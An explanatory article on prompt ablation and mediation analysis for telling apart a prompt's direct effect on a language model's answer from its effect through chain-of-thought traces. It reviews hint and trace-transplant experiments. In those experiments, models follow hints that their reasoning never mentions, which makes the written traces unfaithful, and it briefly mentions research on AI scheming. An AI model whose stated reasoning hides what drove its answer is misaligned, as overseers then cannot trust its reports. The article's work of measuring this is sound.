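# Controlled Prompt Ablation: Telling the Effect of Intermediate Reasoning Text from the Effect of the Rest of the Prompt

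## The attribution problem: several things change at once

Controlled prompt ablation is a way to find which part of a language model's input is responsible for its output. A researcher removes or replaces one part of the input, leaves the rest unchanged, reruns the model and compares the outputs. Sometimes this is easy, as when a researcher tests whether the word "please" in an instruction matters by deleting it and rerunning the model many times. It is harder when the model writes or receives more text before it answers, because that text tends to change along with whatever the researcher changed.

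An intermediate text is any text that comes between the original request and the final output. The best-known kind is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model writes for itself before answering. Other examples are a reworded version of the question and a plan written by another model.

### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the network might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the network produces an end marker.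 All the text the network receives at a given step is its context. The context begins with the system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's words and usually hidden from the user, followed by the user's question and every token the model has already produced.

The attribution problem starts with the tokens the model generates, because they become input for the tokens that follow. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* puts a high probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. The question is the same at both steps, so the change comes from the model's own first word. A reasoning trace does the same on a larger scale. By the time the model reaches its answer, its input includes the trace as well as the question.

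The program picks tokens at random, so the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. The amount of variation depends on the temperature, τ. The program divides the network's raw scores u by τ before converting them into probabilities, softmax(u/τ). In the textbook's example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time.

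In practice, identical requests often produce different texts even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 completions of one request at temperature zero yielded 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The post attributes the differences to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

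For a model that reasons first, chance comes in twice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process as two draws. From the prompt x the model M draws a trace, c ~ M(· | x). It then draws an answer from the prompt and the trace together, y ~ M(· | x, c). One prompt can lead to many traces, and one trace to more than one answer; *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) makes use of this by sampling several answers for each of several traces. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is therefore too little to go on when the question is what caused what. Put together, the two draws give

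P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over every trace the model could write. This is only bookkeeping, but it shows the difficulty: the prompt x sits in both factors. Edit the prompt, and the edit may change which traces the model tends to write, and also which answer it tends to give after any particular trace.

### How an intermediate text gets into the context

Usually the model writes the trace itself. Nobody controls what the trace contains, and it varies with the prompt and from run to run.

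In prompt rewriting, by contrast, a program (often another language model) rewords the request before the answering model receives it. If the answering model also receives the original request, either version could contribute to a better answer. Otherwise, its only information about the request comes from the rewrite.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) describes a further complication that arises when one system writes a plan for another, as in image generators that produce a planning passage before the image. A language model's trace and its answer share one context, but a plan for an image has to pass through a text encoder first, and some encoders drop everything after 77 tokens. A sentence in such a plan can therefore have no effect on the image because the encoder dropped it.

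In the remaining case, an experimenter writes the text. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ask a model for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, open its trace with a sentence about avoiding Einstein, and let it continue. The question is identical with and without the inserted sentence, so it cannot have caused a change in the list. However, the model goes on reasoning after the insertion, so the measured effect includes whatever the sentence did to the rest of the trace. The sentence may also be one the model would never have produced; one version gives hatred of humans as the reason for leaving Einstein out. Inserted text is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues find that the two can have different effects.

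### The causal graph

The prompt can affect the output in two ways. The direct effect is the prompt's own influence on the output, since the prompt is still in the context when the model answers. The indirect effect occurs through the intermediate text, which the prompt influences and which in turn influences the output. The total effect is the full change in output when the prompt changes and the model generates new intermediate text.

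Zaman and Srivastava use this graph. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use one with four boxes, because many reasoning models first produce long thinking text and then a tidier set of steps for the user. They point out that in a model that writes from left to right, any token can depend on every token before it. The architecture therefore permits all the arrows. Finding out which arrows have an effect for a given model and task requires an experiment: changing the content of one box, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the answers change.

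Each way of getting a text into the context corresponds to a different causal graph. A rewrite that replaces the original request removes the direct arrow from that request to the answer. When an experimenter supplies the whole intermediate text, there is no arrow from the prompt to the text, because the prompt doesn't affect what the text contains. When the model writes the trace itself, both of these arrows remain, along with the one from the text to the answer. People mostly care about this last case, but it is also where a simple before-and-after comparison is least informative.

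The graph has no box for the model's internal states. If the model computes something from the prompt while producing the trace, does not write it in the trace, and uses it in the answer, the graph counts that influence as part of the direct route. "Direct" means only that the influence did not pass through the words of the trace. The model may still have done intermediate computation.

### Ablation, confounds and the professor's hint

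A prompt component is a separable part of what the model reads, such as the system instruction, the question, a hint or the intermediate text. An ablation removes or replaces one component and holds the others fixed to measure what that component contributes. A confound is anything else that changes with the component being tested and could explain the result instead.

The standard illustration is Clever Hans, an early 20th-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells how his trainer was unknowingly cueing him with an exhaled breath. The sum and the cue always came together, so further correct answers could not have shown which one Hans was responding to. A control condition in which the questioner does not know the answer could show this, because it removes the cue but keeps the sum. In work on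 language models, the control condition is often a control text, which replaces the intermediate text and keeps some of its properties, such as length, but removes others, such as content.

An effect here means a behaviour change, which is a shift in the distribution of the model's outputs. For a multiple-choice question, that means a change in how often the model picks each option over many runs. If one run ends in A and another with an edited prompt ends in B, this doesn't establish a behaviour change, because the unedited prompt may also sometimes end in B. Summerfield and colleagues make this complaint about research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They argue that quirks in the inputs and randomness in the outputs will produce some odd behaviour on their own, so researchers need to know how much of it to expect by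 chance.

Suppose a model usually reasons its way to A on a multiple-choice question. Following Zaman and Srivastava, a researcher adds a sentence before the question saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researcher chooses B at random from the options the model did not pick. The model then writes a new trace that gives reasons for B and never mentions the professor, and it answers B.

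The hint may have changed the answer directly. The model would then have answered B after almost any trace, and the reasons in the new trace would not have affected the answer. Or the hint may have changed the answer by changing the trace, for example by getting the model to consider B early and drop a line of argument that would have led to A. In that case the new trace might lead to B even if someone deleted the professor from the prompt. The hint could also have worked by both routes. Close reading of the trace can't settle which of these happened, because a trace that omits the professor is compatible with all of them. The trace's faithfulness, meaning whether it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, is a separate question.

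### Why "with reasoning minus without" does not identify the cause

A common shortcut is to run the model with its reasoning switched on, run it again with reasoning switched off, and credit the difference in score to the reasoning. Xu and colleagues write this difference, for a prompt p and a planning text t, as

V(t | p) = E[score | p, t] − E[score | p, no text].

They object that V combines the effects of the extra tokens, any knowledge the text recalls, and the composition it lays out for the picture. Other researchers have raised scores on the same image benchmarks just by rewording the prompt, without making any claim about reasoning. The subtraction would still be positive if the planning passage worked only as a longer prompt.

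In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) raises the same problem for language models. Asking for a chain of thought changes both the visible text and the amount of computation, since each additional token requires another pass through the network. Wang also makes the much stronger claim that reasoning takes place mainly in the network's hidden states. One can reject that claim and still accept the methodological advice to vary one factor at a time, pair each change with a matched control, and state beforehand which results would count against each explanation.

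The subtraction is enough for someone who wants to know whether reasoning is worth the extra computation on a certain task. It doesn't explain how reasoning affects the answer, because switching reasoning off can also change how the model uses the rest of the prompt. Suppose the researcher switches reasoning off, keeps the professor's hint, and the model still answers B. The hint may work directly, with the trace having had no effect. Or the model may rely on the hint far more than it would after working through the problem, because it now has only the question and the hint to go on. If the answer goes back to A instead, the content of the trace may have carried the hint's influence, or the additional tokens may have given the network the computation it needed to use the hint.

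So when an output changes after an intermediate text has entered the context, several explanations compete with the idea that the reasoning in the text was responsible:

- Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which might help whatever the words are.
- Many traces begin by restating the question, and having it in the context twice could be what helps.
- The text may contain new information, such as a fact that the prompt lacked, which would have worked as well if someone had added it to the question.
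- There may be a stated answer in the text, an explicit final answer that the model can copy without using the steps before it.
- Position can matter: in a case study by Hao and colleagues, the model attributed a hint to the user when it stood in the user's message, and treated the same hint as its own decision when it stood in the trace.
- Researchers often switch reasoning on by changing the instruction, for instance by adding "think step by step", and the new instruction may alter the answers by itself.
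- It may be sampling noise, in that the model would have given the second answer to the first prompt on another run.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and a control that addresses one may leave others in place or introduce a new one. For example, replacing a trace with meaningless filler of the same length keeps the number of tokens constant, but it removes the restated question, the recalled facts and the stated answer all at once. It also makes the model answer after text it would be unlikely to write itself.

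## Direct and indirect effects: crossing prompts with reasoning texts

In the example of the professor's hint, the prompt and the trace changed together. A crossed design separates them by running every combination of the two. The researcher gives the model the prompt without the hint, x₀, and the prompt with it, x₁, and saves the trace it writes for each, r₀ and r₁. Pasting each trace after each prompt gives four contexts, and the model answers many times from each. In two of these contexts, the model sees one version of the prompt followed by the trace it wrote for the other.

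### The four cells

Let Y(x, r) be the rate of a behaviour, here answering B, when the model has prompt x and intermediate text r in its context. For instance, Y(x₀, r₁) is how often the model answers B when the prompt doesn't mention the professor but the model wrote the intermediate text after reading the professor's opinion. The rates in this table are invented.

| | Trace written without the hint (r₀) | Trace written with the hint (r₁) |
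|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint (x₀) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint (x₁) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

From these rates the researcher computes four quantities:

- Total effect: Y(x₁, r₁) − Y(x₀, r₀) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40
- Direct effect: Y(x₁, r₀) − Y(x₀, r₀) = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10
- Indirect effect: Y(x₀, r₁) − Y(x₀, r₀) = 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25
- Interaction: Y(x₁, r₁) − Y(x₁, r₀) − Y(x₀, r₁) + Y(x₀, r₀) = 0.05

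A before-and-after test covers only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it measures only the total effect. The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect is the change from swapping in the new trace while keeping the original prompt. Together they add up to 0.35. The remaining 0.05 is the interaction, which appears only when the hint and the new trace are both in the context. The hint adds 0.10 after r₀ but 0.15 after r₁, perhaps because r₁ leaves the model close to undecided and a professor's opinion can then change its answer.

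These definitions come from mediation analysis, the part of causal statistics that deals with effects passing through an intermediate variable. Researchers had long isolated direct effects by holding the intermediate variable constant. Indirect effects were harder to isolate because there is no variable to hold constant that would switch off the direct route. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) solved this by leaving the cause at its original value and giving the intermediate variable the value it would have had if the cause had changed. For a language model, that means keeping the original prompt and pasting in the trace from the changed prompt.

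### How much of the effect went through the text?

The share of the hint's effect carried by the trace depends on which prompt is used to measure it. Under the prompt without the hint, swapping r₀ for r₁ raises the rate of B by 0.25, which is 62.5% of the total effect. Under the hinted prompt, the same swap raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.60, which is 75% of the total effect. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the second includes the interaction between the hint and the trace, which can't be attributed to either route alone.

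Both conventions are in use. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992. In the invented example these are 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.40. Pearl called the same direct effect the "natural direct effect" but measured the indirect effect under the original prompt, which gives 0.25. His two effects add up to the total in linear models, where there is no interaction. He shows that in general the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, going back from r₁ to r₀ under the hinted prompt changes the rate by −0.30, so the total effect is 0.10 − (−0.30) = 0.40.

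Which prompt to hold fixed depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The unhinted prompt is suitable for predicting whether a trace written under a hint would mislead a model that never saw the hint, and the hinted prompt for predicting how much replacing the biased trace would help if the hint stayed in the prompt. Reporting all four rates lets readers calculate either effect.

The whole effect can come from the interaction between the prompt and the reasoning text. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers when treated. A trace ending "so I will go with the suggestion above" could work the same way. It might settle the answer when the prompt contains a suggestion and have no effect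 otherwise. The share of the effect credited to the text would then be 0% or 100%, depending on the prompt used to test it.

A share also stops making sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl takes an example from the philosopher Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. If the direct effect were +0.30 and the indirect effect −0.20, with no interaction, the total effect would be +0.10 and the intermediate variable's share would be −200%.

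Even the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. Pearl notes that one could measure effects as ratios. In the table, r₁ multiplies the rate of B by 2.25 without the hint and by 2 with it, so the text has a smaller effect under the hinted prompt when measured as a ratio, although its effect there is larger when measured as a difference. A small positive interaction is therefore weak evidence that the model combined the hint with the trace in some special way.

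An experiment can change only the reasoning text and still not measure an indirect effect. Hao and colleagues, who inserted the sentence about avoiding Einstein, tested two kinds of inserted hint on 50 queries and three models. They sampled 100 responses per query and condition, 45,000 in total including the baseline, and counted how many still included the expected item. A large fall in that count is an effect of the inserted text. But measuring the indirect effect of a prompt hint requires the trace that the hinted prompt would have produced, and their traces did not come from hinted prompts.

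Pearl also distinguishes between natural and controlled direct effects. For a controlled effect, the researcher sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value, for example by giving everybody the same dose of aspirin. In a prompt experiment, the researcher puts the same prepared text after both prompts and compares the answers. The controlled direct effect can depend on the prepared text, as the hint's effect differed between r₀ and r₁.

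### Why a language model can fill all four cells

In Pearl's main medical example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes the course of the disease. A trial with a treated and an untreated group gives the two diagonal cells, in which each group takes whatever aspirin it normally would. Measuring the direct effect requires treated patients who take only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. Measuring the indirect effect requires untreated patients who take as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. But a researcher can learn that amount only by treating those patients, who are then no longer untreated. As Robins and Greenland pointed out, the researcher would have to test the same people under each condition in turn, which is rarely feasible.

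A researcher can test the same language model under both prompts from the same starting state, which is not possible with a patient. The model's weights do not change between runs, and it retains nothing from a previous run unless the researcher puts it in the context. The researcher can therefore collect both traces from the same model and run all four combinations of prompt and trace as often as the budget allows. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention in practice. Here the researcher carries it out by copying the trace from one run and pasting it into another.

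Researchers who study people usually have to rely on assumptions to estimate the missing cells. One problem is that a trait of the patients may affect both the intermediate variable and the outcome. For example, sicker patients might take more aspirin and also recover less often. To use Pearl's formulas for estimating the effects, the researcher must find and adjust for a set of such traits, or assume that none exist. With a language model, the researcher can rule out this problem by having the program make fresh random draws for the answer, independent of those it made for the trace. The earlier draws can then affect the answer only through the tokens they produced, which are in the context.

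The diagonal cells check the pasting procedure. A network computes its internal states from the tokens in its context, so it should reach the same states, apart from small numerical differences, whether it wrote a trace itself or a researcher supplied the same tokens. Pasting r₁ back after x₁ should therefore reproduce the ordinary hinted rate. If it does not, the procedure has changed the input, for example by omitting a marker at the end of the trace. In the other two cells, the network recomputes its states under the new prompt, so only the words of the trace carry over, without anything the model had worked out from the hint but left unwritten.

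### When a trace does not fit its new prompt

Crossing prompts with traces can produce combinations that would not occur naturally. A trace written with the hint might contain the sentence "the professor thinks B, and that seems right". After the prompt without the hint, this sentence refers to a professor nobody has mentioned. The model might disregard the reference as a mistake, or it might use it as new information. If it uses the reference, the researcher has only moved the hint from the question into the trace. The researcher could use only traces that omit the hint, but would then learn nothing about traces that mention it. Another option is to delete the references, but then the researcher is testing an edited text.

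A single saved trace can also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 70% of the traces from the hinted prompt make the model answer B at a rate of 0.60 when pasted after the unhinted prompt, and that the other 30% do so at a rate of 0.10. The average is 0.45, as in the table. A researcher who saved only one trace would find an indirect effect of either +0.40 or −0.10, although the average is +0.25. Sampling more answers from that trace would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the average.

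The effects of a prompt are therefore averages over traces. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the trace and the answer, Pearl's formulas become

direct effect = Σ_r [P(B | x₁, r) − P(B | x₀, r)] · P(r | x₀)

indirect effect = Σ_r P(B | x₀, r) · [P(r | x₁) − P(r | x₀)],

where the sums run over all traces r. The direct effect averages the influence of the hint over the traces that the model writes without it. The indirect effect keeps the unhinted prompt and changes how often each trace occurs. In practice a researcher draws a sample of traces from each prompt and several answers for every combination of prompt and trace.

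The definitions also assume that the inserted text is complete and that the model only has to answer. If the model goes on reasoning, the researcher has fixed only part of the text. For example, if the researcher inserts the first half of r₀ after the hinted prompt, the hint may lead the model to write a second half that favours B. The experiment will count this as a direct effect of the hint, even though it passed through text. How much this matters depends on the task. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies what happens when one model receives parts of a trace written by another. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, models forced to answer at once mostly extracted an answer already present in the trace. When they could continue, they used the trace to support their own reasoning before answering. So the same inserted text can appear to work differently depending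 on the instruction that follows it.

### Hints that the trace never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava apply Pearl's method to traces that omit the hint, so that a trace placed in a prompt without the hint doesn't refer to a missing professor. Critics have dismissed such traces as rationalisations written after the hint had fixed the answer. If so, adding the trace to a prompt without the hint should do little to make the model give the hinted answer.

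The experiments test three kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. One is the sentence about the professor. Another puts the answer in metadata attached to the question. The third uses black squares to mark the correct option in a few worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. The questions come from the OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy datasets. The main experiments use gemma-3-4b-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which are all fairly small models.

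Instead of counting answers, they read off the probability p_h that the model gives to the hinted option. With x for the original question, x_h for the hinted one, and c and c_h for the traces written from each, their two measures are

NDE = E_x[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E_x[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)],

where NDE and NIE stand for natural direct and natural indirect effect, and E_x is the average over questions. Both start from the original question with its own trace. The fourth cell, p_h(x_h, c_h), does not enter either formula, even though the ordinary hinted run supplies it. The two results can therefore show which route is stronger when it acts alone, but not how much they add when they act together.

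With the professor's hint, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three models on every dataset. The direct effect was clearly larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b-it on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The results also varied by hint, with the direct effect generally larger for the metadata hint and the indirect effect generally larger for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the metadata reveals the answer, so the trace serves to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough that the model uses them while reasoning. That would explain the pattern, but the experiment compares only three hints, which differ in more than subtlety.

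The printed examples show how a trace can change without mentioning a hint. One model is asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without the hint, it reasons that the path must be complete and chooses "closed". With the hint in the metadata, it writes that electricity needs an unobstructed path and concludes that the path must be "open". In another example, about fossilised wood in an Arizona desert, the hinted trace leaves out the discussion of glaciers and grasslands and goes straight to "forest".

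The hinted traces also lowered the total probability of the options that the hint did not favour, in some cases even when the hint's direct effect was indistinguishable from zero. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace can influence an answer by making the alternatives less likely as well as by making the hinted option more likely. If the model put all its probability on the options, the alternatives' total would fall by exactly as much as the hinted option's probability rose. The two changes can differ because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, so this result partly concerns how firmly the model settles on any option.

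They also used the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into scores for words. Tokens related to the hint, such as "professor", never appeared in the trace, but they showed up in the later layers at the start of numbered reasoning steps and near words like "however". This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote the trace, but it does not establish that the trace then affected the answer, which is why they needed the mediation experiment.

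Results were less uniform on two larger models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed an indirect effect of the professor's hint on both datasets tested, and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B showed one on StrategyQA. On OpenbookQA, every Qwen trace contained words from the hint, which left none to analyse. For the metadata hint, Qwen's indirect effect was negative. Traces it wrote with the answer in the metadata made the hinted option less likely when they followed the original question. As with the birth-control pill, the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, so a single figure for the share carried by the trace would be meaningless.

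Zaman and Srivastava thus have good evidence that the words of these traces can change an answer, but it is less clear which words do so. All the hinted traces they print end with a stated answer, and copying that answer would be enough to produce a positive indirect effect. Because the experiment treats each trace as one block, it can't separate the effect of the stated answer from the effect of the rest of the trace.

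Another problem is that the hinted option is always one the model did not pick, so the original trace c already leads away from it. Any other trace, even one that changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, is likely to support that option more than c does. Adding a neutral sentence before the question, such as "A Stanford professor wrote this question", would show how much of the effect arises this way. The problem is unlikely to explain the result for gemma-3-4b-it, which switched to the professor's option on 1,427 of 2,376 ARC-Easy questions (60%). It is a more serious worry for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which switched on 161 (7%).

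### Moving a trace sentence by sentence

In their transplant experiment, Macar and colleagues move a trace from a hinted prompt to an unhinted one a sentence at a time, to find out where the hint's influence enters. They consider several possibilities. The hint might make the model write reasoning so poor that a model without the hint would immediately correct it. It might change one part of the trace, such as the initial reading of the question or the final weighing of evidence. Or it might introduce a slight bias that builds up.

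Macar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 100 times each with a hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of this trace, let it continue 100 times and recorded the answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace.

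The unhinted model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part grew longer. In most cases the increase was gradual, with no single sentence causing a jump. The model also did not immediately reject the reasoning, as it might have rejected an obvious error. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases the many small choices a model makes as it reasons, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back over a step. For example, they found that "Wait", a word such models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. An earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, also argues that hidden information can bias a series of choices and still leave a plausible text.

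This experiment uses only the unhinted-prompt row of the table. It measures how the indirect effect accumulates, although the model writes the rest of the trace itself. Because the prompt no longer contains the hint, any pull towards the hinted answer must come from the transplanted sentences. Without matching runs under the hinted prompt, the results do not show how large the direct effect is, or whether the same sentences would have had more influence if the prompt still contained the hint.

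Macar and colleagues chose these 40 questions because the hint worked, so the rising curves show only how a hint operates when it succeeds. In earlier research they cite, more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer.

The selection of traces is another problem, because every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer. A trace that ends in B will tend to lead the model to B, whatever caused the model to write it. An unhinted model sometimes chooses the same wrong option, and if Macar and colleagues had transplanted traces from those runs, the curves might have looked much the same. That comparison would separate the hint's effect on the trace from the ordinary progress of an argument towards its conclusion. The lower frequency of "Wait" is more helpful on this point because they counted it across their full set of traces, not just the 40 they picked.

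They also estimated how much of a prompt's effect passes through the reasoning text without moving any text between prompts. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant based on a résumé in which only the name changed, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. For eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, they sampled 500 traces per name, grouped similar sentences and used a regression to predict the decision from the name and the kinds of sentence that appeared. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and white male names, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

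This percentage is not comparable with the 62.5% or 75% from the invented table, because nobody held the prompt fixed and exchanged the traces. The regression can also attribute an effect to a sentence that only records a decision the model has already reached. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which goes with a negative decision 99% of the time but has hardly any causal effect. When they instead measured how each kind of sentence shifted later decisions, the kinds that favoured a yes or a no differed in frequency between the two groups of names in the direction of the bias, with a modest correlation of 0.25.

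### Scoring one fixed response under both prompts

Sampling takes most of the computation in these designs. In the transplant experiment, a trace of 50 sentences would require 5,000 continuations for a single question. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, generate only two responses, one from each prompt. They then run each response under both prompts, keeping its text fixed, and record the model's next-token probabilities at every position. The model can process a whole response in one pass, so the four combinations of prompt and response take four passes.

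At each position they compare the next-token probabilities under the two prompts, p and q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)],

where v runs over possible next tokens. They restrict the sum to the most probable tokens. The divergence is zero if the two prompts lead to identical predictions and grows as the predictions differ. Since the preceding words are the same in both runs, the difference at each position comes from the prompt. The method can detect a shift from 30% to 40% in the probability of a word, which would be very hard to notice by reading a few sampled responses.

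Im and colleagues use it on accounts in which people describe an ethical conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The altered prompt adds the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With this suggestion, agreement with the community's verdict fell from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. These falls may understate how many answers changed, because a push towards "wrong" also brings some answers into agreement with the verdict. In a sample of 500 responses per model, a keyword search backed by manual reading found explicit references to the suggestion in at least four of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's.

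In one example, a passenger complained about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. When Im and colleagues simulated removing the suggestion at a single token, Gemma became more likely to write that the attendants' "behavior" was poor, rather than the "service", and that they had treated the passenger "unfairly". The suggestion had affected how the model framed the situation as well as its verdict.

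The meaning of such a score depends on its position in the response. At the final answer, with the whole trace fixed, the difference between the prompts is a direct effect, and scoring both responses under both prompts fills all four cells for that pair of traces. Inside the trace, the differences show where the prompt pushes the model towards other words. This is the beginning of an indirect effect, but the scores cannot show whether the model would have reached a different verdict after writing "behavior" instead of "service". To find that out, a researcher has to let the model continue, as in the transplant experiment. With only one response per prompt, the scores for a single question also depend on which two responses the model happened to write.

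Because the words are fixed, the method is also well suited to studying how the direct effect arises inside the model, which the causal graph does not show. Im and colleagues trained a small additional network to edit the model's internal activations until its predictions under one prompt resembled those under the other. They used it to find the tokens that mattered most, then tested these on the unmodified model by activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. Many of these tokens had little to do with the argument. One group was line breaks, indentation and punctuation, and the other was the words of the question that follow the suggestion. Patching both groups removed 16.2% of the divergence between the prompts in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, several times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. This leaves most of the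 suggestion's influence unexplained, and the study covers only one dataset and one sentence of advice. Still, some of what the table counts as a direct effect passes through the response itself, in activations at tokens whose text shows no trace of the advice.

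## Control texts: separating content from length, extra computation and repetition

A crossed design treats each trace as a single block, so it cannot show whether an effect comes from the reasoning in the trace, its length, the restated question or the stated answer. Control texts can separate these by replacing the trace with a text that shares some of its properties. If the model answers differently after the two texts, the shared properties cannot explain the difference.

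### What each substitute removes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example problem about a people called the Huhulians. Among them, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. The model's trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and ends by naming option D. A researcher could replace this trace with any of the following.

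| Substitute | What stands where the trace stood | Rival explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, with the same instruction as before | A change in the instruction | Length, extra computation, the restated question, recalled facts, the stated answer |
| Empty field | Only the markers that normally open and close a trace | The instruction and the format around the trace | The same as deletion; the empty field may also prompt a hasty answer |
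| Dots | As many dots as the trace has tokens | Number of tokens and position of the answer | Everything the words convey, and the strangeness of the text |
| Irrelevant prose of equal length | A passage on another subject | Length, position and the presence of ordinary sentences | The restated question, recalled facts, the stated answer, distraction by the new subject |
| Shuffled text | The trace's own words in random order | Length and vocabulary | Harm done by the disorder itself; the answer is still there to copy |
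| Paraphrase | The same content in other words | Exact wording, including any information hidden in it | Recalled facts, the restated question, the stated answer |
| Question repeated | A second copy of the question | The benefit of reading the question twice | Length (unless padded), recalled facts, the stated answer |

Unlike the other control texts, a paraphrase keeps the content of the reasoning and changes the wording. If the model does as well with the paraphrase, the exact wording was unnecessary. Dots keep the length but remove the content, so equal performance with dots means the content was unnecessary.

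Comparing two control texts with each other often helps. For example, one text can be a copy of the question followed by dots, and the other can be dots alone. If both have the same total length, comparing them isolates the effect of restating the question, since neither contains any reasoning.

### Three controls from 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight worked examples with written-out reasoning before each question, and the model imitated them. This greatly improved large models' results on maths word problems. To find out why, they changed the examples in three ways and tested two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, mainly on the GSM8K word problems.

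To test whether the benefit of reasoning came from producing an equation to evaluate, Wei and colleagues used examples that contained only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K, but it did help on datasets whose problems take one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off the question. They concluded that the GSM8K problems were too hard to turn into an equation without some reasoning in words.

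Another version replaced the reasoning with dots to test whether the extra computation alone was enough. The models did about as well as with ordinary examples without reasoning. However, there were only as many dots as characters in the equation, and an equation such as 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 has fewer than 20, while a full trace runs to several sentences. So the experiment did not rule out that more dots would have helped.

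In the last version, Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer to test whether the worked examples helped simply by activating relevant knowledge. The examples still contained all their reasoning, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own. Accuracy again stayed near the baseline, so the reasoning in the examples was not enough by itself. A trace could still help by recalling facts about the particular question, because here the model answered before writing those facts down.

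### Four tests on the trace itself

Lanham and colleagues worked on traces that a model had already written. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant and collected 100 traces per question on eight multiple-choice tasks, with an average of four sentences per trace. They then added a fixed line after each trace to prompt the model for the single most likely answer.

The early-answering test cuts off the trace after each sentence and has the model answer at that point. If the answer stops changing before the trace ends, the remaining sentences cannot have produced it. On three sets of school science questions, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

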